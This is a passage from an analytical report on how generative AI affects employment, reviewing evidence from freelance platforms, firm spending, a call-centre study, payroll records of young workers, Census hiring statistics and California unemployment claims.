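In the Upwork data, writers who found any work in a month took 4.7 percent fewer jobs and earned 5.1 percent less, so their income per job barely changed, though the earnings figure is imprecise. Demirci and colleagues found that clients' maximum budgets for writing, software and engineering jobs rose by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison groups. They measured this among clients who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of clients, but it could reflect changes in the work those clients asked for.

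That second possibility, a composition effect, is a serious one. Suppose a client used to post five simple jobs at $50 and five hard ones at $250, for an average of $150. If ChatGPT takes over three of the simple jobs, the average rises to about $193, even though no freelancer is paid more for the same work. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs listed slightly more skills, which is consistent with this explanation.

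Teutloff and colleagues estimate that the budgets clients posted fell by about 12 percent, with a confidence interval from roughly −23 to +1 percent. They report this as no significant change and take it as a sign that clients wanted less work at the same price, but the data are also consistent with a price cut of a tenth or more. In the exposed parts of the platform that Liu and colleagues studied, total payments fell by more than postings did, so either a smaller share of postings led to a paid contract or the contracts paid less. None of the teams could compare the price of the same job before and after, so for now the platforms provide much better evidence of displacement than of re-pricing.

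### What clients bought instead

Platform records can't show whether a client who stops posting has turned to AI, hired an employee or given up on the project. Stevens (2026) tried to fill that gap with payment records from Ramp, Stevens's employer, which thousands of firms use to pay bills and manage staff cards. *Payrolls to Prompts* measures the shares of each firm's spending that went to freelance marketplaces and to OpenAI and Anthropic from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. It is the only spending or posting study here with data beyond 2023.

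More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the spring of 2022 paid for none three years later. Over roughly the same period, freelance marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

To estimate how much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance spending, Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by how heavily they relied on freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, on the theory that heavy users had the most to gain from AI. Two difference-in-differences regressions then compare heavy users with the lightest, the first on the share of spending going to AI companies and the second on the share going to marketplaces. Dividing the first result by the second gives the estimate.

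AI's share of spending rose by 0.8 percentage points more for the heaviest users than for the lightest, and the freelance marketplaces' share fell by 15 points more. On a $1 million budget, that is $8,000 more for AI and $150,000 less for freelancers, or about 5 cents of AI for each dollar of freelance work cut. Stevens reports 3 cents in one place and a 20- to 25-fold saving in another, which would imply 4 or 5 cents. For the next-heaviest users the estimate is 30 cents, and it is statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure is between 3 and 30 cents, so the price of replacing a person, as people may quote it, is still very uncertain.

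A deeper problem is that the design selects firms that spent unusually heavily on freelancers in one particular quarter. Freelance work comes in bursts, so a firm selected at the peak of a burst will usually spend less later, with or without AI. Stevens finds that the heaviest users' marketplace share was already higher in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and acknowledges this as a possible pre-trend. Any part of the 15-point fall not caused by AI makes AI look cheaper than it is.

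Stevens's cost figures also leave out Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose AI products are hard to separate from a firm's other payments to them. They exclude the wages of staff who now write the prompts and check the results, which Stevens could not observe. Most of the money that left the marketplaces did not go to OpenAI or Anthropic, and some of it may have gone to employees or agencies doing the same work.

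But across all the firms in the same data, AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell. Most of the new AI spending can't have replaced freelancers, because the firms never spent that much on them. Stevens says the results describe how firms shift their budgets and do not show that AI reduces total demand for labour.

### An AI assistant in a call centre

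The best-known evidence from inside a company looks much more positive. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software firm and its contractors. Most worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from owners of small American businesses by online chat. The firm introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

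The firm gave the assistant to about 1,300 agents at different times, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research. This staggered roll-out lets researchers compare agents who have the tool with colleagues who don't have it at the same date. The firm also assigned chats to agents at random, so those with the assistant weren't getting easier customers.

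Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 percent, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months and no assistant. The best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the model had learned the best agents' habits and was passing them on to the others. When the software crashed, agents who had used it still did better than they had before it arrived, which suggests they had learned from it rather than just copied it. Customers were also politer and less likely to ask for a supervisor.

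Fewer agents left, because more of the newer ones stayed. In the first version of the study, from 2023, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond cite estimates that 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave every year and that each departure costs the employer $10,000 to $20,000.

None of this shows what happened to the number of jobs. The researchers had no data on wages, on the firm's overall demand for labour or on whom it hired. The productivity gain is compatible with a large loss of jobs. If a firm's 1,000 agents each resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, it could handle the same customers with about 870. With 60 percent of its agents leaving each year, or about 50 a month, it could get down to 870 in under three months by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. The remaining agents would still be more productive and perhaps happier.

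Better retention makes this harder to spot. If turnover at the same firm fell from 60 to 50 percent, it would need to hire 100 fewer people a year even if it kept all 1,000 posts. The agents who stay would benefit, but applicants would find fewer openings.

The firm might also keep everyone, for example by offering support to customers who previously had to manage without it. In Bessen's formula, this depends on how strongly demand responds, and there is reason to expect a weak response in customer support. Customers contact support when something breaks, and faster agents don't change how often that happens. If the agents work for a contractor in Manila, any job losses would not appear in the American payroll records that most of the research uses.

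### From freelancers to employees

In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article for the Washington research organisation the Brookings Institution, members of the Upwork team give two reasons for expecting employees to feel the effects later than freelancers. Employment contracts are rigid, and AI at the time could do only some of an employee's tasks, which range from answering emails to managing people, whereas a freelancer may be hired just to write one page. Hui and colleagues warn that, because of this difference in tasks, the effects on ordinary jobs may differ in size from their estimates.

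Teutloff and colleagues' data provide the best test of that caution because clients state how long they expect a job to last. These are the changes in postings for substitutable skills relative to unaffected ones, converted from the published logarithms.

| Expected length of job | Change in postings | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% | Yes |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% | No |
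| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% | No |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% | No |

The estimated loss is smaller for contracts that are closer to regular jobs. Extended to permanent employees, this pattern would imply very little loss, at least in 2023. But the estimates for longer contracts are noisy. The interval for the longest contracts runs from about −21 to +12 percent, so their loss could be nearly as large as the one for short jobs.

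Work that disappears from a freelance site may still be done by a company's own staff. A marketing assistant with ChatGPT, for example, can write the blog posts that the company used to buy from freelancers. Teutloff and colleagues suggest this to explain why postings for beginners on the platform fell by about 15 percent in complementary skills, where overall demand was stable, even though experiments find that AI helps beginners most. Companies whose own junior staff became more capable would have less reason to hire junior freelancers. On this account, the call-centre and freelance findings are compatible, because AI's effect on workers depends on whether employers give them the tool or use it to do without them.

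Some of the freelancers may also have found work elsewhere, though Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers use several sites at once and that clients rarely treat online and offline hiring as alternatives. Only 16 percent of the freelancers in their writing sample were based in the United States, so most of the losses they measured would not appear in American employment statistics.

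Two papers look at the freelancers who stayed. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who use generative AI in their own work while their clients can use it to avoid hiring them. The paper calls this position the "adoption bind". *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that such freelancers risk losing skills in a cycle. As their work loses value, they have less time to learn anything deeply, which makes them more dependent on the tool and lowers the value of their work further. Employees usually have an institution around them that can slow this down. Both papers describe how the pressure works, but neither measures how many people it has pushed out.

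In American payroll records, young workers have done worse than their older colleagues in the first years of generative AI. This would not have happened if either the freelance or the call-centre pattern held for employees generally. On Upwork, established writers lost at least as much as beginners, and in the call centre beginners gained most.

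## The employment gap for young workers in US payroll records

The most detailed evidence on young employees comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their analysis of its records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025 and have revised it several times. The title compares young workers in jobs exposed to AI to the canaries that warned miners of gas, because these workers may be the first to feel an effect that later reaches others. The August 2026 revision covers data to June 2026. It changed both the headline measure and the number, so the figures from different versions don't form a single series.

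### The firms and workers in the sample

The study covers some of the more than 26 million people whose employers use ADP. The team keeps only firms with pay records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that the totals don't jump when ADP gains or loses a client. It counts only these firms' full-time employees under 70, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. To look further back, the team also uses a smaller panel of firms present since January 2018.

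The fixed list of firms leaves out every firm that opened or closed during the period, and firms that survive tend to grow. Employment in the panel rose by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, twice the 3.1 percent growth in all American payroll jobs outside farming. When the team lets firms enter and leave, total employment falls by 3.7 percent. The panel also misses graduates who join a start-up instead of an established bank, so if more graduates are doing that, it overstates their job losses. The pattern by age and exposure looks similar when firms can enter and leave, but ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average employer, so this check doesn't fully rule out this overstatement.

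ADP's researchers use the job description, industry and location to assign each of more than 7,000 standard job titles to an official occupation. The team then attaches the 2023 exposure score by Eloundou and colleagues and sorts the occupations into five groups. Each group has the same number of occupations, but the groups differ greatly in employment. The employment shares below are for November 2022 and come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results monthly. The occupations listed are among the largest in each group.

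| Exposure group | Share of employment | Typical occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 6.4% | Freight handlers, hotel cleaners, home health aides |
| Second fifth | 13.7% | Repair workers, nursing assistants, stock clerks |
| Middle fifth | 13.9% | Registered nurses, truck drivers, schoolteachers |
| Fourth fifth | 27.7% | Sales managers, lawyers, graphic designers |
| Most exposed fifth | 38.3% | Customer service staff, accountants, software developers |

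ADP's system probably assigns some workers to the wrong occupations. In the team's lists, the largest occupation in the most exposed fifth is chief executives, and the largest in the middle fifth is taxi drivers and chauffeurs. Neither is likely to be so common among full-time staff at mostly large employers. Random errors would make the gap look smaller, while systematic errors could make it look larger or smaller.

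The results depend on how the team fills in missing job titles. It takes the title from the same worker's most recent earlier record or, failing that, from the next later one. Using both earlier and later records, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth was 12 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. The fall is 7 percent using earlier records alone and 8 percent with no filling in. One likely reason is that a later record can supply a title missing in 2022, but June 2026 is the last month and has no later records. Using later records therefore adds more workers at the start than at the end. This should lower measured growth in all five groups, so it should affect the gap between them less than the figure for each group. Employment in the least exposed groups grew under all three methods.

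### Employment as a whole

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent. The team sees at most a mild slowdown in exposed work and no evidence of economy-wide displacement. Since the most exposed fifth holds more than a third of the sample's jobs, large net losses there would be easy to detect. However, exposed employment might have grown by more than 4 percent without AI.

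Young workers are too few to affect total employment much. In November 2022, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the payroll records, and 57 percent of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. This exposed group made up about 4 percent of all employees, so even an 11 percent fall in its size would lower total employment by less than half a percent.

### What a gap of 19 percent means

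Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2 percent over the period, while employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11 percent for those aged 35 to 40. For the younger group, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most AI-exposed fifths of jobs, which lowered the group's total by about 6 percentage points. It grew by 10 percent in the other three fifths, which raised the total by about 4 points.

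The kept-pace gap of 19 percent comes from dividing one group's growth factor by the other's (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). It doesn't mean that employers dismissed 19 percent of their young staff. Even the fall of 11 percent compares two largely different sets of people. By June 2026, three years and seven months after November 2022, roughly nine in ten of the original group had turned 26 and left the age group, whether or not they had kept their jobs. Most of the people in the 2026 group were between 18 and 22 when ChatGPT appeared.

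The payroll data fit a drop in hiring better than a wave of layoffs, since the researchers trace the employment gap mainly to fewer hires and find no rise in departures to explain it. For example, suppose a software firm had 20 developers under 26 in 2022, and 18 of them had turned 26 by 2026. If the firm kept all 20 but hired only 13 new graduates, it would now have 15 developers under 26, a fall of 25 percent without a single dismissal. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

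The decline extends across many occupations. Employment of young workers rose in about 60 percent of the occupations in the fifth least exposed to AI, but in only about 30 percent of those in the most exposed fifth. Young software developers have had some of the steepest losses. By September 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak, according to an earlier version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Employment also fell among young customer service staff, while among home health aides it grew more for young workers than for their older colleagues.

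Programmers alone don't account for the gap. In one set of estimates, employment of young people grew by 19.3 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. The difference is 19.0 points when all computer occupations are excluded and 16.6 points when technology firms are excluded. With each of five other exposure scores, young employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent. The agreement between scores is weaker support than it may seem, because much of their similarity comes from separating desk work from manual work.

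### Older workers in the same occupations

For each age group, the team calculates how much employment changed in each of about 600 occupations between November 2022 and June 2026. A regression weighted by employment then gives the average growth in each exposure group minus the average in the least exposed fifth. The table shows the results in percentage points for the panel of firms present since 2018, before adjustment for other differences between occupations.

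| Age | Fourth fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5* | −17.9* |
| 26–30 | −6.4* | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −4.5 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +6.5* | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The 17.9-point figure (−0.179 in the paper's units) has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 25 points. It is close to the 19 percent kept-pace gap, but the two measure different things. The first is the difference in growth rates between the most and least exposed fifths, while the kept-pace gap compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three and divides instead of subtracting.

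Comparing younger workers with older ones helps rule out some other explanations for the gap. If demand for accounting had slumped, 45-year-old accountants should have lost work along with 23-year-olds, and they did not. Whatever widened the gap seems to have particularly affected people at the start of their careers. But the comparison can't rule out a general slowdown in hiring, which would also hurt the young most because most older workers already have a job and most new graduates need to be hired.

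The effect also fades gradually with age. In the panel of firms present since 2021, workers aged 26 to 30 in the two most exposed fifths fell behind by 7 to 9 points, and both estimates are statistically significant.

Employment of young workers grew only 1.3 points slower in the middle fifth of occupations by AI exposure than in the least exposed fifth, but 14.5 points slower in the fourth. A steady decline across the groups would have been better evidence that exposure drives the losses. The sudden drop comes roughly where the occupations change from nurses and truck drivers to managers and office staff, who differ from them in many ways besides exposure to AI.

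### The gap since 2022

Measured the same way, the gap grew from 15 percent in data through July 2025 to 19 percent in data through June 2026. AI systems improved quickly over that period and more firms began using them, so the timing fits an effect of AI, although many other things also changed.

The early part of the gap is harder to link to AI. In a February 2026 update using the broadest set of controls, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. It attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. A late start is plausible, since few employers could have reorganised their recruitment within months of ChatGPT's release. But the 19 percent figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes the earlier declines.

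### Automation and complementary use

If AI is responsible, the losses should be greatest where people use it to do the work and smaller where they use it to help them do it. The team tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude as automation or complementary use. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with the highest automation shares. It showed no clear pattern across occupations ranked by complementary share, and the group of occupations with the highest complementary share was among the fastest growing.

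These comparisons overlap because occupations with high automation shares also tend to have more Claude use of every kind. The average occupation in the top automation group accounts for 0.73 percent of conversations, compared with 0.05 percent in the lowest group. The team therefore used a single regression to estimate how automation share, complementary share and overall use are each linked to employment growth, holding the other two constant.

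Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 2 points for every older group. Neither complementary use nor overall use has a statistically significant link with employment among young workers. Among workers aged 41 to 49, growth was 2.4 points higher in occupations with one standard deviation more complementary use. With newer Claude data, from September 2025 to April 2026, growth was 8.4 points lower for automation at ages 22 to 25 and again 2.4 points higher for complementary use at ages 41 to 49.

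Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this age pattern as their most direct evidence on how AI affects employment. A general slump in office work is a less likely explanation, because there is no obvious reason it would follow how people use a chatbot. But the favourable result for complementary use comes from older workers. For young workers, the estimate is 1.6 points in the older data and −1.0 points in the newer data, and neither differs reliably from zero.

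A job's label can also change between datasets. Supervisors of office staff are listed as an example of the highest automation group in the March 2025 data but of the highest complementary group in the later data. Receptionists and accountants also have high automation shares, so if employers had reasons other than AI to hire fewer juniors for routine office work, the automation share could capture that too.

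### Textbook knowledge and experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI could hurt a 23-year-old accountant and spare a 45-year-old one because language models are good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, and worse at tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. The older accountant also knows which client's figures to distrust, and may get more done with an assistant that handles the routine checks.

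To test the idea, the team had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, read the descriptions of 7,514 job titles and rate each from 1 to 10 on how much it depends on codified knowledge and, in a separate request, on tacit knowledge. The instructions listed mathematics, law and programming as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiation, coaching and mechanical repair as examples of tacit knowledge. The team averaged the ratings for each occupation and split the occupations into high and low on each scale.

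Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend heavily on codified knowledge. Among mid-career and senior workers, it grew faster in occupations that depend heavily on tacit knowledge. After adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the result for older workers holds, but the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant. This is unsurprising because the instructions defined codified knowledge partly as what formal education teaches. The result for young workers therefore adds little to the observation that they have fared worse in occupations that employ many graduates.

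### Where the losses are largest

The team can't test directly whether firms that adopted AI cut back on young staff more than firms that didn't, because ADP hides the firms' identities and nobody can match them to records of AI use. Instead, the team compares states, using Anthropic's figures to sort them into four tiers by Claude use relative to the size of the labour force. Young employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 percent in the tier with the heaviest use, and the decline was smallest in the tier with the lightest use.

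One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but states don't adopt AI at random. States with heavy use may have more technology companies, many of which were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom. By region, the fall was about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South.

Young women have done worse than young men, mainly because they work in different occupations. In 2022, 66 percent of the women aged 22 to 25 in the sample worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, against 51 percent of the men. According to the dashboard, employment in the most exposed fifth has shrunk since November 2022 by 4.5 percent a year for young women and 2.5 percent for young men. In the least exposed fifth, it has grown by 1.3 percent a year for women and 2.7 percent for men. The difference in growth between the two fifths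 is therefore similar for both, at 5.8 percentage points a year for women and 5.2 for men.

### How the headline went from 13 to 19 percent

The headline number in the third main version measures something different from those in the first two, so the three-point increases from one version to the next do not by themselves show a growing gap.

| Version | Data to | Measure | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
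| August 2025 | July 2025 | Within-firm regression | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Within-firm regression | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Kept-pace gap | 19% |

Applied to the July 2025 data, the new measure gives 15 percent, so the comparable increase is from 15 to 19.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' original headline estimate, a 13 percent relative decline in young workers' employment, came from a regression that compares jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm. If a bank halves its hiring of both young tellers and young cleaners, the drop doesn't widen the estimated gap.

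The percentages in the first two versions also look slightly too high. The November 2025 estimate was a fall of 15 log points (0.15 on the natural log scale), which is a fall of 14 percent, since e^−0.15 is 0.86. The 16 percent figure matches e^0.15, or 1.16, which is the ratio of the less exposed group to the exposed one. The revision gives the first version's estimate as 11.7 log points, which is a fall of 11 percent.

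Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they changed the measure because the new one "requires no modeling choices". Anyone can check it with a single division, without a statistical model, but it still depends on decisions about which exposure groups to combine, which firms to include and how to fill in missing job titles. An appendix to the revision shows that the old measure had also become less reliable. The table gives the within-firm estimates for ages 22 to 25 in log points, relative to the least exposed fifth. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.

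| Data and sample | Fourth fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version, strict sample | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −11.7 (p = 0.02) |
| June 2026 data, strict sample | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) |
| June 2026 data, minimal restrictions | −11.3 (p = 0.003) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |

The strict sample includes only firms with at least ten young workers in every month and a minimum number in each exposure group. With the original rules and the latest data, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth of occupations has more than halved, to about 5 percent, and is no longer statistically significant. That would have been the headline result in August 2026 had the team kept its old method. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth has held up.

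The team attributes the shift to changes in its data processing. It improved the conversion of ADP's occupation codes into the codes that the exposure scores use, and it began filling in missing job titles, whereas earlier versions had dropped workers without one. The within-firm estimates are probably more sensitive to such changes. Under the strict rules, a firm needs to average only about two young workers in an exposure group, so moving one or two people to another group can change that firm's result a great deal but hardly affects totals across thousands of firms.

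The within-firm estimates are also much smaller than the raw difference of 19 points between the most and least exposed fifths, though they cover fewer firms. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from differences between firms, because young people in exposed jobs tended to work for employers whose young workforce was growing slowly overall. AI could also explain this if firms that adopt it recruit fewer young people for every kind of job, but so could other problems in those firms' industries.

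### Why the findings are descriptive

In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure to AI had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before generative AI. But in the revision they say that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. They also report that the gap shrinks when they adjust for education and is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

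Brynjolfsson and colleagues still think AI may play a meaningful part, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and because the losses closely follow automation and age. But in their summary of the revision, they say they can't yet say definitively whether AI caused the changes, and they call the six facts descriptive.

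## Jobs not offered versus jobs lost

American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, against an expected gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That figure is the small difference between two huge ones, because millions of Americans start a job in any given month and millions leave one. Every change in employment breaks down this way:

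employment next period = employment now + hires − separations

Separations include everyone who leaves, whether they quit, retire or lose the job. Dividing hires and separations by current employment gives rates, and a group's growth rate is its hiring rate minus its separation rate. Suppose a group of 100 workers normally has 30 hires and 30 separations a year, and this year it shrinks to 90. This could happen because separations rose to 40 while hires stayed at 30, or because hires fell to 20 while separations stayed at 30.

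An age group's employment in more exposed occupations also changes as workers age into and out of the group without changing jobs, and as some move to less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked both factors in their payroll data and found that neither changed enough to explain the employment gap for young workers.

### A post that nobody fills

Suppose an insurance office has ten claims handlers, and one quits to move to another city. The manager doesn't advertise the post because AI now drafts most of the routine letters. The handler who quit chose to leave, and the other nine still have their jobs. The loss falls on the person the manager would have hired, who can't be identified and doesn't know they missed out on a job.

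Leaving the post empty is still displacement in the sense used here, because the employer wants fewer workers now that AI does some of their tasks. But the employment records would look the same if the manager had left it empty because the office was losing customers.

The loss can also fall on someone who would never have worked at the insurance office. The manager might have hired an experienced handler from a rival firm, which would then have needed a replacement, and so on until some employer hired a person without a job. Economists call this a vacancy chain. The last person hired is often just out of education, so when a post for someone with ten years' experience goes unfilled, a beginner can miss out on a first job.

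These cases appear very differently in the records that researchers use. The table compares each case with what would have happened if the office had not used AI.

| What the office does | Hires | Separations | Unemployment claim | Layoff announcement | Worker reports losing a job to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses a handler | No change | One more | Often | Only if the firm publicises it | If the handler blames AI |
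| Leaves a post empty after a handler quits | One fewer | No change | None | Rarely | No |
| Cancels a planned post for a graduate | One fewer | No change | None | Rarely | No |

### Fewer hires in the Census records

The broadest American evidence on hiring by age comes from the Census Bureau's quarterly hiring statistics. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, divided these statistics by industry and state, then sorted the industry-state pairs into five groups by exposure to AI.

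In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, employment of this age group in those industries fell by 12 percent after regression adjustment, mainly because of the drop in hiring, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed industries slowed slightly.

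By early 2025 the hiring rate in the exposed cells had largely recovered, which Tucker attributes to the smaller number of people employed. In a hypothetical group of 100 young workers, 25% leave each quarter and employers hire 25 replacements. If employers permanently cut hiring to 22 a quarter, the group shrinks towards 88 workers, and the hiring rate climbs back towards 25% even though employers still hire only 22 people a quarter.

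| Quarter | Workers at the start | Hires | Separations | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 25 | 25 | 25% |
| 1st after | 100 | 22 | 25 | 22% |
| 2nd after | 97 | 22 | 24.3 | 22.7% |
| 5th after | 91.8 | 22 | 22.9 | 24.0% |
| 11th after | 88.7 | 22 | 22.2 | 24.8% |

The number of hires never recovers in this example. The hiring rate climbs back toward 25 percent only because the group has shrunk until 22 hires nearly replace the people who leave. A restored hiring rate therefore means that employment has stopped falling, but the number of openings may still be permanently lower.

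Unlike the main payroll panel, Tucker's data include new firms, so the missing hires can't simply be graduates who joined start-ups. A handful of sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but Tucker finds the link between exposure and fewer young hires across most of the economy. The main drawback is that everyone in an industry gets the same exposure score, so a bank's cleaners count as exposed and a hospital's programmers count as less exposed. That probably makes the measured effect smaller than the real one.

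The timing is harder to interpret. An immediate fall matches the date of ChatGPT's release, but it is suspiciously quick, since hardly any employers were using the technology in early 2023. Either managers hired less because of what they expected AI to do, or something else affected the same industries at around the same time.

To separate these, Tucker ran a triple difference, which measures how hiring of young workers changed relative to older workers in exposed industries, then subtracts the same change in less exposed ones. A slump that affects workers of all ages in an industry cancels out. In some of these estimates, the trends in employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Tucker suggests remote work and rising education in exposed occupations as possible reasons. Interest rates may also account for part of the decline.

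Backfill hires, meaning people hired to replace someone who has left, dropped abruptly for young workers compared with older workers in the same industries when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Job gains followed the same pattern. The fall in backfill hires resembles the insurance office's empty post, but on a national scale, although the figures can't show why managers left the posts empty.

### Fewer departures as well

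Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined hiring and separations by occupation in the ADP payroll records. Since 2022, both rates have fallen at every age and every level of AI exposure, a pattern economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. Among young workers, the drop in separation rates was no smaller in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, but hiring rates for the two groups diverged after 2022.

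Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the fall in separations as the opposite of what displacement would imply, but they apply "displacement" only to people who already have jobs.

This result does not rule out a rise in dismissals. The separation rate counts both people who quit and people who lose their jobs, and workers quit less when few employers are hiring. Suppose 40 of 100 young workers used to quit each year and 10 were dismissed. If 30 now quit and 14 are dismissed, separations have fallen from 50 to 44 even though dismissals have risen by 40 percent. Fewer separations can also reduce hiring, because an employer whose staff stay longer has fewer posts to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a similar warning.

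A general hiring freeze could produce part of this pattern even if AI had no effect. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, which is when a freeze would affect them. The payroll team looked at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar divergence in both, so the timing of graduation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The pre-trend from the pandemic is a bigger problem, and it appears in these flows too. In 2020, hiring fell less in exposed jobs and separations fell more.

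Dallas Fed researchers, whose study is summarised in the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, reached much the same conclusion about which workers are missing. They found that youth employment in exposed occupations is lower mainly because fewer people go straight from outside the workforce into a job, rather than because of layoffs or a lower chance of finding work among the unemployed. These entrants include students taking their first job. If they stay in education or stop looking for work, the official unemployment rate doesn't count them. Atkinson, one of the Dallas economists, calculates that even if every one of the missing young workers had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022.

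Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), who worked from résumés, also found that slower hiring explains the drop in junior staff at firms that adopt AI.

### Unemployment claims in California

If experienced workers are losing their jobs to AI, some of them should be applying for unemployment benefit. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, using the state's claims records. People who file a claim pick their last occupation from a list, and the team, at the University of California's California Policy Lab, gave each occupation a score for its exposure to AI. They used the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues and a score based on Claude use. "High exposure" means the top quarter of scores, which includes customer service representatives and software developers.

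Statewide, the researchers found no surge in unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI. Claims from the high-, middle- and low-exposure groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026, excluding the pandemic months. Highly exposed occupations produced 27.8 percent of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3 percent in 2023–25, an increase that was not statistically significant. Monthly updates since then also show no surge. According to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), highly exposed occupations accounted for about 49,800 new claims a month in October 2026, down from 50,500 in September. Both figures are seasonally adjusted three-month averages.

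Some groups did worse. Claims from people with a bachelor's degree and a highly exposed job rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, while claims from graduates in less exposed jobs rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and stayed above the level in the rest of the state. Claims also rose sharply in the information and professional services industries.

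The timing does not fit AI very well as a cause. Claims peaked eight months after ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring boom, and some of the rise between November and July is seasonal. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of people filing claims began to climb several months before ChatGPT existed. By May 2026 the graduates' claims had fallen to about 16,000 a month, erasing two thirds of the increase, even though many more firms were using AI. Claims were still about a quarter higher than in late 2022. Hyman and colleagues find this remaining increase harder to attribute to the pandemic, but they don't conclusively attribute it to AI.

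They also tested whether claims would reveal AI layoffs at all. They picked six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, and took the layoff dates from legally required advance notices. Claims from these employers' staff had been around 100 a week but jumped in the week of the layoffs, with a disproportionate number from highly exposed occupations. After allowing for normal turnover, they estimate that about 58 percent of the people affected filed within ten weeks.

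This is good evidence that claims respond to mass layoffs, but weaker evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because claims would have jumped the same way if the six employers had given a false reason for them. The 58 percent also means that about four in ten did not file, even after large, public layoffs. Benefits in California are capped at $450 a week, and some people find new work before they apply.

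Unemployment claims are least useful for studying workers aged 22 to 25, the group that matters most in the payroll data. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among young workers, which they say isn't surprising because many haven't worked long enough to qualify or don't know they can apply. Their study therefore can't confirm or contradict the hiring gap at those ages. It does show that more graduates in exposed jobs were losing them, at least in California. Payroll headcounts can hide such losses, since total employment in an occupation need not fall if most of the people who lose jobs soon find similar work.

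### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

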